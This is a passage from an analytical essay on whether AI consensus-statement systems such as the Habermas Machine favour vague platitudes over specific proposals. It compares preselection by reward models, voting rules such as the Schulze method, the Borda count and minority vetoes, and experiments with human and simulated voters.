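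The published examples include some clear positions. One group of four discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and three opposed a ban. The preselected statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home. Two members strongly agreed with it, one somewhat agreed, and the member who wanted a ban somewhat disagreed. The version without preselection proposed a ban in homes where children are present. One member agreed with that, one disagreed, and two were neutral.

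Both statements are specific, but the one that took the majority's side was more popular than the one that tried to compromise with the minority. This fits the case where people value substance and most of the group already accepts the same commitment.

In another example, which the team picked at random from the divisive questions, five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices. The preselected statement supported subsidies for employed people not claiming benefits. It copied most of one participant's paragraph almost word for word, including a remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle". Another participant opposed subsidies altogether. The vaguest statement on this question came from a small prompted model without preselection, and supported subsidies in so far as people saw them as in the national interest.

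A few examples cannot show how often preselection removes specific drafts, but they rule out the worst case as a general description of this system. All of these results come from the 2022 Chinchilla models, which are far behind current ones. A newer generator could produce a different mix of drafts, and the calculation shows that the outcome can depend heavily on that mix.

### How outside raters judged the statements

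The best evidence against the charge of blandness comes from the 2024 comparison with human mediators, for which Tessler and colleagues recruited 155 raters who had taken no part in the discussions. These raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view than the mediators' statements. If preselection had reduced the statements to slogans, the raters would probably have scored them poorly on informativeness.

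The machine's statements also had more room for information, averaging 125.9 words compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the team controlled for length, but length may still partly explain the outside ratings.

A statement can also be clear or informative without committing to a policy. "Our city needs clean air" is clear, but it doesn't say what the city should do. Another statement could give the price of a road charge in other cities, the likely effect on traffic and the main objections without recommending anything. Raters could reasonably call it informative, and both supporters and opponents of the charge could endorse it.

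Tessler and colleagues describe a way this could happen. They note that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse one because it fairly reflects a range of opinions, including a disagreement the group has accepted. For example, "Most of us support a charge, but some worry about people who work at night" is an accurate and useful report. Someone who opposes the charge can endorse the statement as a description without accepting the charge, and that difference matters when the group needs to make a decision.

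The comparison also has no group free of pressure to seek approval. The human mediators had been promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred, so they too had a reason to avoid controversial commitments. The machine outperformed them on informativeness, but this doesn't show how its selected drafts compare with its discarded ones. The experiment was designed to compare the machine with people, and it used the same generation of Chinchilla models.

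The team converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then placed them on a line from "agree" to "disagree" for each question. About 96 per cent of the group statements fell within the range of their own group's opinions. But a proposal for a £4 charge and a platitude that avoids the subject might both land in the middle of that line, so a statement's position between two camps does not show whether it proposes anything.

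### Scoring specificity directly

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what preselection might remove. They asked 44 university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic applicants. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, used interviews with 90 people in the United States to estimate how much each of them would support a policy. The students whose policies attracted the most support received a $50 bonus. They could all revise their text and check the new estimate as often as they liked, which is roughly what preselection does automatically.

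The researchers scored each version for specificity on a scale from 0 to 3. Applied to the city charge, the scale would look like this:

| Score | Content | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aspiration that anyone could share | "Transport should be clean and fair." |
| 1 | A direction without details | "The city should charge drivers." |
| 2 | At least one concrete detail | "The city should charge drivers £8." |
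| 3 | Several details, often linked | "The city should charge drivers £8 on weekdays and spend the money on buses." |

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, scored the statements. On 12 pilot statements, its specificity scores agreed closely with those of human coders. The rubric had separate scores for specificity, giving reasons and acknowledging other views, which were combined into an overall quality score.

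Part of the experiment compared students who could listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their views with students who saw only how predicted support was distributed. Both groups raised predicted support from around 50 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent. Statements from the group with access to the clips scored higher for overall quality (0.46 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ravi and colleagues conclude that quality and popularity were not equivalent.

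That conclusion is about overall quality, and most of the gap between the groups came from acknowledging other views. Average specificity was almost the same, at 1.68 and 1.57, so comparing the groups cannot show whether more specific policies received less support. Somewhat reassuringly, students with a financial reason to maximise approval still wrote policies that fell, on average, between a direction and a concrete detail. However, these averages cover every version a student tried, so the final versions could have been vaguer.

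In interviews, some students said they made their texts vaguer on purpose. One who could not hear the interviewees described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Another, who could hear them, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Others tried to win support by adding commitments. One added a higher minimum wage for first responders after hearing concerns about skilled workers. Another added a subsidy for small businesses, but predicted support hardly changed.

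People might have welcomed the subsidy, but a concession helps a draft through preselection only if it raises the draft's predicted approval. The commitment model does not account for concessions whose appeal the predictor misses. GPT-4.1's estimates matched the interviewees' known positions on two policies 82 per cent of the time, but predicting how someone will react to a new clause is much harder. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that their support score did not reward specificity and could discourage people from being specific.

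The question affected specificity more than access to the interviews did. In the group that could hear the interviews, specificity averaged 68 out of 100 on the minimum wage and 44 on hiring, and the other group showed a similar gap. It is easier to answer a question about the minimum wage with a number than one about hiring policy. All students did the wage task first, so tiredness may also explain part of the difference. If generators show the same pattern, preselection could do fairly little harm on questions about amounts and much more on questions about principles.

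A real vote from 2024 shows how selecting for agreement can differ from selecting for preference. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe a process with about 120 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, in which participants voted on five messages to people in the region. They note that agreement signals may favour bland statements. The table gives each message's lowest level of agreement in any of the three participating groups, and its rank under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places.

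| Message | Lowest agreement in any group | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

Keeping only the four messages with the highest agreement would have removed the one on occupation and settlements, which participants ranked second. A different scoring rule put it third, still ahead of the message with the highest agreement. Selecting messages by a simulated ranking might have kept it. But the message about violence and dignity, probably the least demanding of the five, came first under both rules, so ranking does not guarantee that the winner will be specific.

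These were actual votes, so mistaken predictions cannot explain the difference between agreement and rank. How much support a statement lost by making a commitment also depended on who was voting. At least 96 per cent of each group agreed with self-determination for both peoples, which is a substantial commitment, but all the participants were peacebuilders. The wider public might well have been more divided.

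Another recent experiment, in Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), repeated selection over five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero built language-model agents to represent Swiss lawmakers, using their speeches, votes and other records from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 legislative projects, a mediating model wrote four drafts on behalf of a party. The agents rated how well each draft represented their lawmaker's view, and the draft with the highest average rating became the party's statement for that round. The mediating model then used the agents' feedback to write four new drafts for the next round.

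The main measure was coverage, the share of a party's internal factions that felt represented. A faction counted as represented if its agents' average rating was at least 3.75 out of 5. The generated statements often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly among left and centre-leaning parties.

Higher coverage is useful if the aim is to reflect disagreement within a party, but coverage does not measure how specific a statement is. Gudiño-Rosero grouped lawmakers into factions by how they had voted, so some factions may have wanted opposite outcomes. A statement could cover opposing factions by finding a compromise, reporting each side's reasons or avoiding the point in dispute. The agents could complain that something was missing, which might discourage empty statements, but the rating was based only on a one-sentence verdict on their overall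 agreement.

The coverage figure for each round is also an average over all four drafts, including the three that lost, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the favourite. The agents rated every draft before one was chosen, so a researcher could study that effect by scoring all four with a rubric like Agora's and checking whether the highest-rated draft tends to be less specific than the others. The same test would work on the batches of 16 drafts from which a Habermas Machine menu is selected, if human participants rated a sample of the discarded ones.

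## When the final vote can choose a specific statement

Preselection does not remove every specific draft, as the 2022 statement on smoking bans showed. What the final vote can do for a statement like the £8 charge depends on the menu and on how participants judge it:

- If the charge is not on the menu, participants cannot choose it, whatever they think of it and whichever rule counts their ballots.
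- If it is on the menu and participants judge it by the same standard as preselection, it loses to any platitude that would have beaten it in the simulated election.
- If it is on the menu and participants judge it by a different standard, it can win, even against a platitude with higher predicted approval.

Participants can't easily tell when something is missing from the ballot. In the survey at the end of each round, Tessler and colleagues asked which text best expressed the participant's current view. Participants picked the final group statement in two-thirds of cases and the paragraph they had written themselves in one-third. People naturally like their own words, and a good personal opinion may be a poor group statement, but in that third of cases the text that best expressed the participant's view had never been on the ballot.

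### A vote that checks the predictions

The Habermas Machine's reward model is trained on rankings of statements by how much people agree with them. People rank statements the same way in the final vote, and the same rule counts the predicted and actual ballots. If the predictions were perfect, the organisers could announce the winner of a simulated election among the four statements on offer without asking anyone, so the human vote only corrects errors in the predictions.

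A specific draft may have reached the menu because its batch of 16 happened to contain no platitudes, which is less likely in larger batches. The final vote is the first time it is compared with the winners of the other three batches. If one of those winners is a platitude that the reward model would have ranked above the specific draft, and the model predicts this group's preferences correctly, the participants will also rank the platitude higher.

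Predictions are most likely to give the wrong winner when a group is closely divided. Suppose a model predicts which of two statements each person prefers, that it is right 80 per cent of the time, and that its errors are independent.

| Real preferences in a group of five | Chance that the simulated vote picks the right winner |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 94% |
| 4 to 1 | 85% |
| 3 to 2 | 65% |

If three of the five really prefer the charge to the platitude, the simulated vote picks the platitude about a third of the time. The participants can correct this only if both statements are in the final vote. They can reject a draft that the model overrated, but they cannot choose one that was left out because the model underrated it.

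One model makes all five predictions, so the errors may not be independent. If it tends to underestimate how much people like specific statements, it will probably do so for several members at once, and counting more predicted ballots will not cancel those errors.

### Five voters and two statements

Suppose the charge and the platitude are both among the candidate statements and everyone's ratings are known. On the seven-point scale, three participants rate the charge 7 ("strongly agree") and two rate it 2 ("disagree"), while all five rate the platitude 6 ("agree").

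| Criterion | £8 charge | Platitude | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5.0 | 6.0 | Platitude |
| Geometric mean | 4.2 | 6.0 | Platitude |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 6 | Platitude |
| Share who agree | 60% | 100% | Platitude |
| Median rating | 7 | 6 | Charge |
| Ranked majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | Charge |

Three people slightly prefer the charge, rating it 7 and the platitude 6. Two strongly prefer the platitude, rating it 6 and the charge 2. The platitude has the higher mean rating because the two prefer it by four points each, while the three prefer the charge by only one. A ranked ballot records only the order, so each person's preference counts equally.

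The charge would win on the mean only if its two opponents gave it an average rating above 4.5, which is more than neutral. It would win on the lowest rating only if everybody gave it a 7. It could never win on the share who agree, because everybody already agrees with the platitude.

Selecting drafts by mean or lowest predicted approval therefore favours platitudes more than selecting them by simulated majority, at least when most of the group accepts the commitment. When only a minority accepts it, selecting by the mean can favour the specific statement instead. If two people rate the charge at 7, three rate it at 4, and everyone rates the platitude at 5, the charge wins on the mean by 5.2 to 5.0 but loses the ranked vote by 3 to 2. With averaging, a few people's strong preference can outweigh a majority's slight one, whichever statement the majority prefers.

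In the original example, the charge wins even though two people disagree with it and all five agreed with another statement on the menu. This may be acceptable if the city has to decide whether to charge drivers, since either decision will disappoint somebody. It is harder to defend if the organisers publish the winner as the group's common ground. Bakker and colleagues warn that people could misrepresent the minority by presenting a consensus statement as unanimous, or use the statement to justify actions it does not support. Whether two people out of five should be able to block the charge is a separate question about minority rights.

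### Different systems, different criteria

The objection that preselection favours platitudes is therefore strongest against systems that use averages, such as the 2022 system and Gudiño-Rosero's simulated parties. If its predictions were accurate, the Habermas Machine would rank the charge above the platitude in the five-voter example.

The two DeepMind teams also trained their reward models differently. The 2022 team, Bakker and colleagues, built its training pairs from ratings and left out any pair whose ratings differed by one point or less. In the example, this would remove the preferences of the three people who rated the charge at 7 and the platitude at 6, but keep those of the two opponents. The team found that leaving out close pairs made the model more accurate even on close pairs, so the omission doesn't show that the model predicted mild preferences poorly. But the model learned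 what people like only from larger differences in ratings. The later team trained on rankings, in which a narrow preference produces a pair just as a wide one does.

The process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders selected participants' posts by scoring each one on its level of agreement in the demographic group that agreed with it least. This is less strict than using the lowest individual rating. If 16 per cent of every group objects to a post, its score is still 84 per cent, but the score falls sharply if the same objectors all belong to one group. The measure also counts people only as agreeing or disagreeing, so strong agreement adds no more to a post's score than weak agreement.

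Konya and colleagues recognised that one low prediction, perhaps a mistaken one, could exclude a post that bridged an important divide. They therefore added a second test based on the algorithm behind Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows readers' corrections to posts when people on both political sides rate the corrections well. The algorithm models each vote using four factors: how readily people agree in general, how readily this person agrees, how widely the statement appeals, and how well the statement's slant matches the person's. It identifies statements with wide appeal and little slant. A post could pass either test to go forward, so a low score in one subgroup no longer ruled it out.

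*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses a stricter version of the lowest-rating criterion. Its system builds a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing among finished drafts. A language model prompted with each participant's opinion estimates how likely that person is to continue the text in a given way. The system then searches for the text that does best for whoever likes it least.

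Blair and Larson describe how such a search can produce vague statements. If every substantive next word would put somebody off, a search that considers only the next token may pick a less informative, noncommittal word. Searching several tokens ahead can help, because a controversial opening may lead to a qualification that makes the whole sentence acceptable. For example, a participant who objects to "The city should charge" might accept the sentence if it continues with "drivers who can easily take a bus".

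On three questions from the Habermas Machine's dataset, their searches produced statements that scored better for the least satisfied participant than the Habermas Machine's did. However, no participants voted on these statements. The score measured how predictable the text was to a model prompted with that participant's opinion, and the system had searched for text that would score well. A familiar phrase about clean air may be easier to predict than a price of £8, so a good score could reflect either agreement or generic wording.

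Experiments with people have not yet confirmed that the choice of criterion matters much. Bakker and colleagues compared selecting drafts by the mean, the geometric mean and the lowest predicted rating. The only clear difference was unexpected: drafts selected by the mean had a higher lowest rating than drafts selected by the lowest predicted rating. The researchers suggest that the criteria often favour the same drafts. But all three criteria select the platitude in the five-voter example, and the experiment did not include a majority vote, so it cannot show whether a simulated election would have chosen more specific statements.

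### What the ballot asks

So far the example has assumed that people who support the charge would rank it above the platitude. But someone who agrees fully with both can't use agreement to decide which to rank first. If all three supporters agreed fully with both and chose between them at random, the charge would win only if all three put it first, which has a one in eight chance of happening.

If the ballot instead asked "Which statement should the city act on?", all three supporters of the charge would probably pick it, because the platitude names no action. The charge would then win 3 to 2, although nobody's opinion had changed. The two opponents could still vote against the charge by picking the platitude, much as they would by choosing the status quo.

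The question of which statement is most useful is less clear, because the answer depends on who will use the statement and for what. A council deciding whether to introduce a charge would learn more from the specific statement. A facilitator trying to calm an angry meeting might reasonably find the platitude more useful. Participants could vote with either purpose in mind.

People seem able to give different answers to different questions about the same statement. When Bakker and colleagues left some members' opinions out of the prompt, those members' agreement fell significantly more than their ratings of quality. But the team warns that people might rate a statement's quality by how much they agree with it. A ballot about usefulness could have the same problem if participants simply called the statements they agreed with useful.

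The peacebuilders rated the messages on a five-point agreement scale and also ranked them, and the two methods produced different orders. Both asked about agreement, so importance may influence how people rank statements even when the question does not mention it. Community Notes instead asks whether a note is helpful. Konya and colleagues applied the same mathematics to votes on agreement, so this kind of algorithm can work with either question.

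Changing only the ballot would not change preselection. A reward model trained on agreement could still remove the charge before anyone could say that the city should act on it. The organisers would also have to collect answers to the new question and train the model on them. The human vote would then go back to correcting the model's mistakes, but both stages would use a standard that favours platitudes less.

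There are also reasons not to ask what should be acted on. The virtual citizens' assembly had no fact-finding stage or expert testimony, which such assemblies usually include. Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as shared information that can feed into later proposals. Blair and Larson likewise recommend treating statements from their system as material for discussion, not binding decisions. A group might be ready to say what it agrees on well before it is ready to choose a price.

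### Strategic and careless votes

If only two statements are on the ballot, participants have no reason to misreport their ranking. Ratings are easier to exploit. If the organisers picked the winner by the average of participants' ratings, the charge's three supporters could rate the platitude 1 instead of 6. Its mean would fall to 3.0, and the charge would win with 5.0. If the two opponents responded by rating the charge 1 and the platitude 7, the charge would still win, by 4.6 to 3.4. If each statement's score were its lowest rating, one person could reduce any statement's score to the minimum.

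Exaggeration is harder during preselection because the ratings are predictions. A participant would have to write a more extreme opinion and hope that it changed both the drafts and the predicted ratings in the right direction. No published experiment on these systems appears to have tested whether people do this. Participants in the studies had little reason to try, since the winning statement did not become policy.

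Carelessness is easier to measure. In the 2022 experiments, participants rated every statement twice, and Bakker and colleagues kept only the participants whose two sets of ratings were reasonably consistent. Of the 1,687 people in the evaluation sessions, 1,164 (69 per cent) passed. Researchers can drop the other 31 per cent from an analysis, but the organiser of a real vote would normally have to count their votes.

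As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the five voters has a 31 per cent chance of voting at random between the charge and the platitude. The charge would always win if everyone voted carefully, but here it wins about 70 per cent of the time. The real effect may be smaller, because people who fail a consistency check are not necessarily voting at random. Carelessness makes a narrow majority for a specific statement less dependable, though it would not favour platitudes in particular. It also limits how accurate predictions can be, since a model can't reliably predict the answers of someone who changes them within minutes.

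### Predicted votes against real ones

Bakker and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of statements that participants had rated differently. It identified the preferred statement more often than six simple methods, including always picking the longer statement and picking the one that shared the most words with the participant's opinion. A second round of data collection improved its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The main text of the 2024 article gives no accuracy figure for predicted rankings, which would help show how often voters need to correct them.

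GPT-4.1's 82 per cent accuracy in Agora came from an easier task. The model had a transcript of an interview about the minimum wage and hiring, and predicted the interviewee's position on those same two subjects. One of the policies was quite specific, a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, so models can sometimes predict reactions to a concrete proposal. But Ravi and colleagues compared the predictions with positions people had stated before the interviews, not with votes on the policies the students wrote.

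Predicting from a short written opinion is harder. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, estimated how likely each statement was as a paraphrase of the person's opinion. The more of the opinion the model received, the better its scores matched the person's ratings, but the correlation was "still somewhat low" even with the full text. The model was small and had no special training for the task, and the data covered only one subject, so a dedicated reward model may do much better. Still, the result suggests that the length of an opinion matters, and the Habermas Machine works from only a short paragraph.

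Another approach is to train a language model to stand in for each participant. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on data from the Habermas Machine project. Given a participant's opinion and a draft group statement, the models learned to write the criticism the participant would make. They were trained on 1,332 discussions and tested on 330 others with different participants.

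Jarrett and colleagues say a good stand-in need not copy a person's words, as long as the process produces equally good outcomes for the participants. When criticisms written by trained stand-ins replaced those of every member, the revised statements received almost the same agreement scores as those based on the real criticisms. However, another Chinchilla model produced the scores, so the experiment compared one model's predictions with another's. The researchers say that people still need to validate the stand-ins.

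One of their examples shows a failure that an average score can hide. A participant accepted the idea of a wealth tax but objected that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger stand-in made the same objection, but the smaller one agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing "the nuances of the issue". In a real discussion, that reply would have left out the participant's objection, and nothing in it would have prompted the generator to revise the text.

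The stand-ins wrote criticisms but did not vote, so their success is little evidence of whether a model can predict a final ranking. Jarrett and colleagues intend them to test procedures in simulation, not to replace people in real decisions.

### Testing specific statements on a ballot

No published experiment seems to have tested how people vote when a ballot of this kind includes both platitudes and deliberately specific statements. Agora scored specificity, but its support figures were predictions rather than vote counts. In the peacebuilders' vote, some messages made stronger demands than others, but nobody had written them to differ in that way.

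In one of the 2022 experiments, participants rated three of the system's statements along with the opinions of the other people in their group, which had not gone through preselection and often took a clear position and gave reasons for it. Bakker and colleagues compared each participant's highest-rated statement with that participant's highest-rated opinion. The system's statement was rated higher in 65 per cent of these comparisons, and in 59.5 per cent on topics that had not appeared in training. A text selected for approval therefore had an advantage, but people quite often preferred one person's unfiltered opinion. The opinions were not written as group statements, and the team did not score them for specificity.

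The comparison with human mediators gave a similar result. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statement had won a simulated election against 15 others, yet participants often preferred the human statement, which no reward model had selected. Again, nobody recorded whether the human statements were more specific when participants preferred them.

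In a fairly simple direct test, researchers would replace one statement on an ordinary menu with a specific draft that preselection had rejected, matched for length because Tessler and colleagues found that length affects rankings. Half the groups would rank the menu by agreement, and the other half by which statement should be acted on. If the rejected drafts lost under both questions, preselection would have done those groups little harm. If they often won when people ranked by agreement, the problem would be the predictions, and if they won only under the other question, the wording of the ballot would matter more.

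## What a minority veto guarantees, and against which alternatives

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues had found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but that result is an average over many groups. Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every group, which they take from a branch of voting theory in which sets of voters have a right to block options.

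### Counting objections instead of support

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the example of 100 people choosing between a, b and c. Sixty rank them a, b, c and forty rank them b, c, a, so a wins any majority vote. If the options are candidates for president, that may be the right result, because 60 per cent of the public would keep challenging b's plans if b won. If they are meeting times, b is probably better, because most people could attend, while a would leave the hall half empty.

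In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed letting every group strike out options in proportion to its size. With m options and n voters, a group of k people can strike out ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1 options, where the brackets mean rounding up. The forty and the sixty can each strike out one of the three options, since 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 both round up to 2, and subtracting 1 leaves 1. The forty strike out a and the sixty strike out c, which leaves b. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core, and Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option.

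Suppose c were not on the list. With two options, the forty can't strike out any and the sixty can strike out one, so the sixty remove b and a wins. The choice between a and b therefore depends on whether c is listed, even though everybody prefers b to c. Whoever draws up the list can give the minority its veto by adding a slightly worse version of the option the minority likes.

The core also tends to be large. Ianovski and Kondratev generated random rankings and found that it contained on average 47 per cent of the options with five voters and four options, and 73 per cent with 100 voters and 100 options. Real opinions are not random, but a minority veto will often leave several options, and another rule is then needed to choose among them. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest average rank.

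### A veto measured in probability

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so a group can't strike out a fixed share of a list. Chooi and colleagues count probability instead. They start from the statement distribution, meaning the probabilities with which a generator, given its prompt, writes each possible statement. A group T out of n voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer to it a set of statements whose total probability is greater than

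1 − |T|/n + ε.

When ε is zero, 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the generator's output to it. When ε is 0.05, they must all prefer more than 75 per cent of the output to it, so a larger ε makes blocking harder.

The allowance ε is necessary because an unlimited supply of statements may contain no best one. If everybody prefers each statement in an endless list to the one before, then with ε at zero the whole group would block every statement in favour of the next. Chooi and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, at least a share ε of what the generator writes consists of statements that no group can block. They also score each statement by its critical ε, the smallest allowance at which no group can block it. A lower score means the statement is closer to common ground.

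### How the generator's frequencies decide

Of the five participants, three prefer the charge to the platitude and two prefer the platitude. Suppose a menu of four statements contains versions of both, every statement counts equally, and ε is zero. The two can block the versions of the charge if versions of the platitude make up more than 0.6 of the menu (1 − 2/5), and the three can block the versions of the platitude if versions of the charge make up more than 0.4 of it (1 − 3/5).

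| Platitudes on the menu | Specific statements | Can the two block the specific statements? | Can the three block the platitudes? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Yes, 0.75 exceeds 0.6 | No, 0.25 is below 0.4 | A platitude |
| 2 | 2 | No, 0.5 is below 0.6 | Yes, 0.5 exceeds 0.4 | A specific statement |
| 1 | 3 | No, 0.25 is below 0.6 | Yes, 0.75 exceeds 0.4 | A specific statement |

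The voters' preferences are the same in every row. The minority is 40 per cent of the group, and the specific statement survives when statements of that kind make up more than 40 per cent of the options. More generally, a group can block the kind of statement it likes least only if its share of the voters exceeds that kind's share of the generator's output by more than ε.

If the organisers use the veto after preselection, the same arithmetic applies to the proportions in the menu instead of those in the generator's output. The two opponents cannot block the charge when 90 per cent of drafts are specific, but they can if preselection turns those drafts into a menu of three platitudes and one specific statement. A minority veto therefore does not fix a menu that preselection has filled with platitudes, and it could block a specific statement that a majority would have chosen.

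Even a statement that everyone prefers to the platitude may be too rare to block it. Suppose all five participants prefer a specific statement, but the generator writes it only 0.5 per cent of the time. If ε is 1 per cent, the whole group needs to prefer more than 1 per cent of the output to the platitude, so this statement alone cannot block it. The group would probably not see the statement anyway, since it has only a 27 per cent chance of appearing among 64 drafts.

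The veto can also favour a platitude because it is the best statement the group can agree on. Suppose five people each want a different transport policy and all rank the platitude second. The other four can block any one person's policy once platitudes make up more than 20 per cent of the generator's output. One person alone can block the platitude only if the generator writes that person's own policy more than 80 per cent of the time.

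### Clones, neutral summaries and an insult

The Schulze method avoids the effect of frequency because it is independent of clones. Nicolaus Tideman defined clones in 1987 as options that every voter ranks next to each other, as all 100 people did with b and c above. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes the result, except that a remaining clone wins if the removed one was winning. Under the Schulze method, the charge beats the platitude by 3 to 2 whether the platitude appears once or fifty times.

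Chooi and colleagues think independence of clones protects the wrong thing. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable, independence of clones treats the 99 as one option, and a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win. Under their rule, the insult is easier to block because it is only one of the 100 statements. With ε at 1 per cent, any group with more than 2 per cent of the voters can block it if its members prefer every neutral summary to it.

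However, this protection depends on how the model behaves. Suppose 30 per cent of its statements insulted a minority with 20 per cent of the voters. To block those statements, the minority would have to prefer more than 80 per cent of the model's output to them, but only 70 per cent would be preferable. A group's veto therefore weakens as the model becomes more biased against it. The Schulze method would still let the majority decide, so neither rule helps a small minority facing both a biased model and a hostile majority.

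Exact clones are also rare. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other, or by how many places apart voters rank them. With at least four options, none of the three best-known clone-proof rules, including the Schulze method, is reliably independent of approximate clones, however close the clones are. The problem seems smaller in practice. In data from Scottish local elections, figure skating competitions and deliberation experiments, the closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner.

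Some common rules fail even with perfect copies. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) lists two of them: plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Under the Borda count, the charge beats the platitude by 3 points to 2 when they are the only options. If the organisers add two more versions of the platitude, and everyone ranks the three versions in the same order, the most popular version beats the charge by 12 points to 9. This matters because the Borda count did well in the experiments of Chooi and colleagues, who recommend it as a simple compromise.

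### Producing an acceptable statement and recognising it

The algorithm that Chooi and colleagues propose is short:

1. The generator writes a batch of drafts.
2. The system picks a voter at random, who removes their least favourite remaining draft.
3. The system repeats the second step until one draft is left.

On a menu with three platitudes and one charge, the charge survives only if all three vetoes go to its supporters, because any opponent with a veto would remove it. This happens in 22 per cent of runs (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). With 40 drafts in the same proportions, at least one charge survives in only about 2 per cent of runs, because the opponents almost always get the ten vetoes they need. The outcome depends less on luck in larger batches and more closely follows the proportions of the voters and the drafts.

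Chooi and colleagues calculate that a batch of on the order of 1/ε drafts is enough to contain a statement that nobody can block, but that identifying one takes on the order of 1/ε² drafts. The table applies their formulas for a 95 per cent chance of success.

| Allowance ε | Drafts needed to contain an acceptable statement | Drafts in the algorithm's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30 | about 10,800 |
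| 0.05 | 60 | about 48,000 |
| 0.01 | 300 | about 1.5 million |

The gap exists because whether a group can block a statement depends on how often the generator writes the alternatives, and the system has to estimate those frequencies from a sample. In the proof, half the voters prefer statement A and half prefer statement B, so the statement that survives is the one the generator writes more often. Identifying it is like working out which way a coin is biased. Telling a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 40 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent reliability, takes about 70 tosses. For 51 and 49 per cent, it takes about 6,800. Chooi and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this growth, either in the number of statements sampled or in the number of questions put to voters.

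By this measure, the 64 drafts behind a Habermas Machine menu would very probably include an acceptable statement at an allowance of about 5 per cent, but they are far too few to guarantee that the algorithm would pick it. The required number doesn't depend on the size of the population, which is useful for a large city. But people won't read 10,800 drafts to find the one they like least, so in practice a model would have to cast most of the vetoes. The guarantee would then rest on predicted opinions, and it could fail minorities whose opinions the model predicts badly.

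### Tests with simulated voters

The guarantee covers the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer statements than it requires. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues drew 100 personas from a set of synthetic people designed using US census data. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote a statement from each persona's point of view, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then scored its winner against the full set.

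To represent the veto, they used a rule that Ianovski and Kondratev had devised, called veto by consumption. All voters "eat" away at their least favourite remaining option at the same speed, so an option that many people dislike disappears sooner, and the last one left wins. Unlike the random algorithm, it gives the same result every time. These are the results for abortion, the most polarising of the topics, over 40 runs:

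| Rule | Mean critical ε | Runs with a score below 0.01 | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 95% | 0.02 |
| Borda count | 0.008 | 88% | 0.14 |
| Schulze method | 0.011 | 75% | 0.14 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.020 | 65% | 0.23 |
| Plurality voting | 0.087 | 45% | 0.33 |
| Statement picked at random | 0.061 | 58% | 0.31 |

Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random on all six topics, probably because a statement can get the most first-choice votes while many other voters rank it near the bottom. The comparison favored the veto rule, since the score measures exactly the property that rule is designed to achieve.

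The Schulze method's average score was about ten times the veto rule's but still close to zero, and on the other five topics it was 0.004 or less. The majoritarian problem that Chooi and colleagues describe was therefore rare in their data. It did occur in the worst runs on abortion, and a guarantee is meant for such cases. Chooi and colleagues found the same order of rules in real rankings, including those from the Habermas Machine experiments.

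The simulation could easily understate the problem, because the prompt told every persona to write a "bridging statement" that sought common ground. The personas may have written few statements that a minority would badly want to block, and few that committed anyone to much. The experiment therefore can't show whether the veto favours platitudes over specific statements.

It is also uncertain how well the rankings represent anybody's preferences. When the researchers had the model score each statement, one version of this method ranked the statements in almost exactly the reverse of the order in which they had appeared. The researchers switched to having the model repeatedly pick its top ten and bottom ten, which almost removed the effect of order. But the rankings still come from the same model that wrote the statements.

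### A generator that does not fit its population

Chooi and colleagues also asked a GPT model to write a consensus statement, varying how much it was told about the voters. They ran this test with mixed voters, with personas whose descriptions contained conservative keywords, and with personas whose descriptions contained progressive ones. The table gives the mean critical ε on abortion.

| Source of the statement | Mixed voters | Conservative voters | Progressive voters |
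|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
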